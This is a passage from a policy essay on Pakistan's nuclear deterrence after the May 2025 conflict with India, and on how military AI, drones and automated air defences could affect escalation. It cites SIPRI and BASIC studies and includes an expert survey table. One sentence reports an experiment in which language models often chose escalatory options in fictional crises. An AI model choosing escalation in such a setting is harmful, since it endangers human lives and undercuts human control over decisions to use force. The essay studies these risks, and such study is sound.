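She also thinks the weapons made it harder for Pakistan to respond. Before it launched any missile, Pakistan had to consider whether India might mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Reports emerged late in the fighting that Pakistan had convened, or was about to convene, the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. Tasleem thinks it matters little whether the meeting took place, because the reports alone showed how narrow the margin for error had become.

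That seems hasty. A meeting would have been some evidence of what Pakistan's leaders were preparing to do, but a rumour of one shows only that people were frightened. Akhtar says there was no meeting and treats its absence as deliberate restraint. An analysis from BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear policy, attributes it partly to Pakistan's greater confidence in its conventional Fatah missiles. Foreign governments may have been alarmed even without a meeting. A comment in RUSI's *What can be learned from the latest conflict between India and Pakistan?* (2025) suggests that Indian strikes close to nuclear command assets may have persuaded major powers that the conflict was getting out of control.

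Zamir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador who defends the bomb, provides the best support for Tasleem's point about constraint. In *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026), he writes that Pakistan held back its Babur and Shaheen missiles in 2025 because it reserves them for nuclear warheads and wanted to avoid unintended escalation. He offers this as proof of Pakistan's responsibility, but it also means that Pakistan had missiles it could not safely use in the war it was fighting. India seems to have taken less care, since Akram and other Pakistanis say the BrahMos missiles it fired can also carry nuclear warheads.

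Tasleem also cites what she saw in Islamabad a year later. The government marked the first anniversary of Marka-e-Haq, its name for the conflict, with victory slogans on buses, posters along the main roads and portraits of military leaders. Nuclear weapons did not feature in these displays. Later that month, officials posted only a few social media messages for the anniversary of the 1998 nuclear tests, although the party that ordered the tests heads the civilian government and has long boasted of them.

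She suggests that Pakistan's strategic elite has had to accept that nuclear weapons have limits. She also offers an explanation based on domestic politics. The army is recovering from a severe loss of public legitimacy, and it gets all the credit for a victory in conventional fighting, whereas it has to share credit for the bomb with scientists and a civilian government. If that is right, the posters are weak evidence about whether the generals have lost faith in nuclear deterrence, because the generals would have had good reason to leave the missiles out even if their faith was complete.

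### Did deterrence hold?

Many Pakistani strategists draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Kazmi (2026), in *Chaghai, Marka-e-Haq and Deterrence by Design*, claims that nuclear deterrence "worked fully" in May 2025. Zahir Kazmi, a retired brigadier who advises the Strategic Plans Division on arms control, was answering other critics and wrote about two months before Tasleem's article appeared. In his account, nuclear weapons prevented a general war without Pakistan having to threaten anyone, and conventional forces restored the balance at the lower level. He takes the end of the escalation as proof that deterrence was working.

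It isn't proof, because the fighting might have stopped for other reasons, including American pressure or India's limited aims. Kazmi also says that full-spectrum deterrence leaves India no room to fight a limited war, but India had just fought one.

Akhtar makes the more careful claim that deterrence "worked at the level at which it was designed to work", because it prevented a general war, though it left room for limited strikes. This is close to the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons make large wars less likely and small ones more likely. Stratheia's *Deterrence Escalation Control in the 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* similarly argues that nuclear weapons were never able to rule out all violence.

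Akhtar and Tasleem differ very little on what happened. Akhtar writes that nuclear weapons "do not automatically deter limited strikes", and Tasleem does not deny that they may deter a full-scale war. They disagree about the standard of success. May 2025 was a success by the standard of the early 2000s, when minimum deterrence covered only threats to the country's existence, but at least a partial failure by the standard of full-spectrum deterrence. Tasleem is right to hold officials to the promise they made in 2013.

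Rakesh Sood, a retired Indian diplomat, has no doubt that nuclear deterrence has helped to prevent full-scale war since 1998. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), he finds leaders on both sides more restrained in their nuclear rhetoric and actions than outsiders usually assume. But he also describes a worrying trend in which India's response to terrorist attacks grew heavier in each of the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025, as did Pakistan's replies in the last two. Two days after the 2025 ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would answer future attacks on its own terms and would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

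Sood raises another problem, which Tasleem's article leaves out. In 1999, a year after the tests, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. Sood thinks Pakistan's military expected the bomb to protect it from the consequences. If he is right, nuclear weapons have made Pakistan less safe by encouraging its army to take risks.

The longer record does not settle whether the bomb has prevented a big war. Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the war of 1971, and nothing comparable has happened since the 1998 nuclear tests, which is a serious point in the bomb's favour. But the two countries also avoided full-scale war for the 27 years between 1971 and 1998. For most of that time neither had an openly declared arsenal, though both had the means to build one by the end. Pakistani sceptics were pessimistic well before May 2025. *Nuclear fears,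 hopes and realities in Pakistan* (2014) concluded that the country was in many ways much worse off than before it went nuclear.

Since the conflict, Pakistan has put more effort into its conventional forces. In August 2025 it announced the Army Rocket Force Command, a separate command for conventional missiles, and in May 2026 it tested a new cruise missile, the Fatah-IV. Tasleem also points to a jump in defence spending and thinks conventional forces have replaced nuclear weapons at the top of Pakistan's military strategy. Kazmi insists that the rocket force complements the nuclear arsenal. Akhtar also sees the two as linked, because Pakistan will feel less pressure to invoke nuclear weapons if it can answer a limited attack without them.

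The survey in *Marka-e-Haq* gives only a rough picture of opinion in Pakistan's strategic community, since its percentages imply that 59 people answered. About 85 percent wanted to change Pakistan's deterrence posture, with 47 percent favouring gradual strengthening and 37 percent a significant overhaul. Khan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deterrence "remains functional". The respondents who wanted change do not necessarily agree with Tasleem, since some of those who want a stronger deterrent may want more nuclear weapons. Akram wants a bigger nuclear role, and proposes that Pakistan consider deploying warheads of its own in response to India's.

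The new rocket force might ease the problem that Tasleem identified in May 2025. With enough conventional missiles, Pakistan could hit back without using those it keeps for nuclear warheads. But India would have to believe in this separation and be able to recognise it during an attack. The new command does not change how a missile looks on radar, and India may have only minutes to judge what is coming.

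## What would military AI change between India and Pakistan?

AI might help India and Pakistan assess an incoming missile in the few minutes they would have, but it might also help each find the other's missiles before launch. Much of the debate is about which effect will matter more.

Sahar Khan, a former deputy director of the South Asia programme at the Stimson Center in Washington, notes in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026) that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. She expects AI to affect nuclear risk through its use in conventional weapons, which could speed up a war and make leaders feel vulnerable.

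### What the SIPRI volume argued in 2020

Saima Aman Sial, who wrote the chapter on Pakistan in Topychkanov's 2020 volume, thought AI could improve early warning and give leaders a fuller picture of their own forces. Pakistan especially needs this because missiles from India would arrive much sooner than those the Cold War powers faced. Pakistan already had some automation. Its National Command Center had a system for tracking strategic weapons around the clock, and Sial had seen biometric checks in use on visits to the Strategic Plans Division.

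Pakistan protects its missiles by hiding and moving them. Tasleem worried that India could threaten those missiles without using nuclear weapons if it combined better surveillance with precise conventional weapons, and that underwater drones might one day threaten submarines too. Pakistan would probably respond with stronger defences or more mobile launchers. She also believed that India's doctrine had shifted towards pre-emption, a claim that Indian scholars such as Manpreet Sethi dispute.

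Her main example begins with India destroying a Pakistani military satellite. India showed that it could do this in March 2019, when it shot down one of its own satellites. In the crisis that follows, Pakistan's leaders might see the attack by itself as a warning. But if they believe that India can also pick out missile launchers automatically from surveillance images, it could look like the start of a disarming strike. Pakistan then has a reason to get its weapons ready, and so does India. Sial expected both countries to move from deterrence towards readiness, which would leave less time to think before a first strike.

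AI matters in this example because of what Pakistan fears will come after the anti-satellite weapon, which does not itself need AI. That fear may be mistaken. Sial points out that states may respond to what they think a rival has done with AI, since its actual progress is secret. She seems to overrate the 2019 test herself when she says it showed that India could hit long-range missiles, because a satellite follows a predictable orbit and is an easier target. She expected Pakistan's political leaders to keep the final launch decision, and insisted that humans must never give up control of it.

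Topychkanov, in his own chapter, follows a crisis through five steps:

1. **Rivalry.** Autonomous surveillance helps leaders follow the other side's moves, and deploying autonomous weapons sends a signal.
2. **Covert operations or surgical strikes.** Armed drones play a key part in the attacks.
3. **Conventional war.** Surveillance and drones keep these roles, but leaders rely more on nuclear early warning and command systems.
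4. **Major conventional war.** The roles are the same, with whole armies mobilised and nuclear forces on full alert.
5. **Nuclear use.** Early warning, missile defence, nuclear command and any autonomous parts of the arsenal all come into play.

He warned that a real crisis might not follow this order, because nuclear signalling had come early in previous ones. He was more worried about two risks that seemed more immediate. Immature sensors could raise a false alarm, and a government with so little time to check it might strike first. Autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons could also make a neighbour fear a surprise nuclear attack. He also thought AI could help each side interpret satellite images of the other correctly.

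Among the other contributors, Maaike Verbruggen, writing about the United States and its allies, warned that faster military planning could leave civilian leaders little time to think. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, wanted robot sentries on India's borders. Topychkanov replied that in disputed areas the other side might take the robots for preparations to attack. Two Sri Lankan contributors proposed limits. Yanitra Kumaraguru wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Malinda Meegoda wanted nuclear risk-reduction centres and an agreement on incidents at sea.

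### What has changed since 2020

In 2020 Topychkanov called both countries' progress with military AI "modest", and Pakistan's was harder to see than India's. Kritika Roy, an Indian contributor, expected India's cautious procurement to delay the use of AI in its weapons for some time. That description is now out of date for conventional forces.

India created a Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, in 2019. By March 2026, according to Sahar Khan, India's equipment included automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted surveillance and counter-drone systems. India had also tested loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Pakistan has less money but has set up AI research centres in its air force. In February 2026, the air force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise in AI-enabled operations in which crewed aircraft worked with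 strike drones.

Both countries are also acquiring drones on a much larger scale. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Indian Army prepared for both short and intense conflicts*, India's army chief described putting them into every formation. Rana (2026) reports in *How the Indian Air Force is preparing for drone warfare* that the prospect of swarm attacks prompted India's air force to draw up a plan for unmanned aircraft. In September 2026 a Turkish company agreed to supply Pakistan with 100,000 first-person-view attack drones over three years, with some local production. In *Beyond Conventional War*, Hasnain, a retired general who commanded Indian troops in Kashmir, expects cheap drones like these to change irregular warfare as well as the conventional balance.

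These numbers are of little use for judging the role of AI, because a person usually steers a first-person-view drone through its camera, and the size of the order is not evidence of how many drones will be able to find targets on their own. Shortly before news of another drone deal, Pakistan's military spokesman denied that his country was in an arms race with India, according to Business Today's *Powerus Pakistan drone deal ups stakes* (2026).

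AI's role in the May 2025 conflict is hard to establish. Ranjan, in *Algorithms are the new ammunition*, credits Akashteer, India's automated air-defence network, with success in the conflict. Anil Chopra, a retired air marshal, praised India's loitering munitions, precision weapons and integrated air defences in an interview with Rana (2026), *‘The future isn’t manned vs unmanned’*. Ranjan is an Indian official, and both men have reason to speak well of Indian systems. Even if Akashteer succeeded, that would not show how much AI contributed, because a network can pass radar tracks to gunners faster without machine learning.

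The role of drones is clearer. They let both countries attack without risking pilots, and they can test an enemy's radars before a larger strike. Khan thinks that the drone incidents now common along the border have made retaliation easier. She worries that in the next crisis, one side will blame the other for a drone that somebody else launched, and automated defences will respond before anyone has checked.

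### What recent studies found

The best data on expert opinion comes from BASIC's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (2025). In July and August 2024, BASIC invited 109 specialists to rate 11 technologies, and 44 replied. Of these, 13 were Indian, 20 were Pakistani and 11 were from outside South Asia. They rated each technology's effect on preventing crises and on managing them, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The table gives the average scores for eight of the technologies, with prevention first and management second.

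| Technology | Indian experts | Pakistani experts | Other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 / 3.1 | 2.6 / 3.1 | 2.5 / 3.0 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 / 3.4 | 3.1 / 3.5 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| AI for weapons | 3.4 / 3.3 | 2.9 / 3.2 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
| AI for command and surveillance | 4.0 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.8 / 3.7 |
| Ballistic missile defence | 4.1 / 4.0 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 3.7 / 3.8 |
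| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 / 3.4 | 2.3 / 2.5 | 3.5 / 3.2 |
| Weapons that physically destroy satellites | 3.4 / 3.3 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 3.3 / 2.9 |
| Quantum technology for command and surveillance | 4.5 / 4.7 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 |

Eva-Nour Repussard, who wrote up the survey, found that Pakistanis generally viewed the technologies more negatively than Indians did. The likely reason is that people judge a technology more favourably when their own country leads in it. But the two groups differed mostly over missiles, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons. They nearly agreed on AI, and Pakistani experts gave AI for command and surveillance a neutral score. That category covers both the early warning Sial hoped for and the tracking of launchers she feared, so the experts may have had different uses in mind.

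Information warfare, which includes faked videos and other propaganda, got the worst prevention score from the Indians and from the experts outside the region. The Pakistanis scored it almost as low, but gave hypersonic cruise missiles a worse score. Information warfare was also the only technology in which the Indians and Pakistanis each thought the other country was ahead.

BASIC also reports that experts tended to see the more mature technologies as more disruptive, but with only 11 technologies, the choice of which to include could easily explain the pattern. The scores show what specialists feared before the fighting of May 2025, not what AI has done. The sample is also small, and many of the respondents already knew BASIC.

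SIPRI returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. They focus on two uses of AI outside the nuclear forces, one of which is software that advises commanders. This software is fairly good at predicting where a missile will land but poor at judging an enemy's intentions, which matter at least as much in a nuclear crisis. Officers under time pressure may accept its advice without checking it, a habit called automation bias. Chernavskikh and Palayer also cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises.

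The other use is autonomy in weapons that could attack nuclear forces. They think large arsenals will probably remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as India's and Pakistan's, may become more vulnerable. Even with AI, a disarming strike would need enough weapons to destroy many scattered and protected targets.

Most of the proposals are modest. Khan wants both governments to promise that humans will keep control of nuclear launches, and to set up a special channel for drone incidents. She also wants a "pause-and-verify" rule for automated air defences, under which someone would confirm an unclear alarm before the system engaged more targets. Indian and Pakistani scholars writing for BASIC suggest extending the two countries' 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, so that it also rules out cyber attacks on nuclear command systems.

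India and Pakistan may find it difficult even to promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle for their own countries in November 2024, but some participants in BASIC's talks thought India and Pakistan could not make such declarations until the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done so. The two governments also differ on autonomous weapons in general, with Pakistan calling for binding international limits and India preferring voluntary rules.

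### How this compares with Tasleem's arguments

Tasleem has not written about military AI, so the comparisons that follow are not hers. Her account of Pakistani nuclear thinking still applies well to parts of the debate.

AI could widen the gap that Tasleem and Dalton saw between Pakistan's fears and what India had deployed. A satellite can photograph a new missile or radar, but it can't show how well targeting software works. The survey answers on information warfare may be an early example, because each side believed the other was ahead and they can't both be right. Sial saw the same problem but took it mainly as a reason to expect instability. Tasleem's work suggests instead checking such a belief before building anything because of it.

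Tasleem's complaint that Pakistan adopted first use without the early warning and surveillance it requires also applies to military AI. AI would need good sensors, suitable data and trained operators to fill that gap, though it can look like a cheap solution. Without them, Pakistan would get the false alarms that Topychkanov described. The Golden Eagle exercise shows that Pakistan's air force is practising with these systems, but an exercise can't show how they would perform against Indian jamming and deception. Tasleem and Dalton expected new technologies to add to the risks of copying NATO, and named cyber capabilities as an example.

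Military AI bears most closely on Tasleem's finding that neither country had much of a plan for ending a war. In earlier crises leaders could improvise, often with American help, because they had days. An exchange between drones and automated air defences might leave them minutes. Even so, a false alarm would be unlikely to cause a Pakistani nuclear launch while warheads were stored apart from missiles. A pause-and-verify rule is a small part of controlling escalation, and it works only if the armed forces have written it into their procedures and practised it beforehand. Tasleem's proposal for a legally binding commitment to keep talking suits such a crisis. The meeting of senior leaders she proposes would come too late to stop the first exchange, but it might prevent the next one.

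Tasleem's scepticism is harder to reconcile with the more alarming accounts. In her 2016 paper she criticised analysts who exaggerated Indian threats, and she could reasonably question claims about AI in the same way. Sial's example depends on India being able to find mobile launchers and hit them before they move, or at least on Pakistan believing that it can. Nobody has shown publicly that AI gives India that ability. A mistaken response to a drone or a radar signal is more plausible, because it requires only ordinary equipment and a frightened operator.

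On that reading, Pakistan should spend money on checking alarms before buying more warheads. But India could improve its tracking software without a visible test or a new launcher, so Pakistan might get proof too late.
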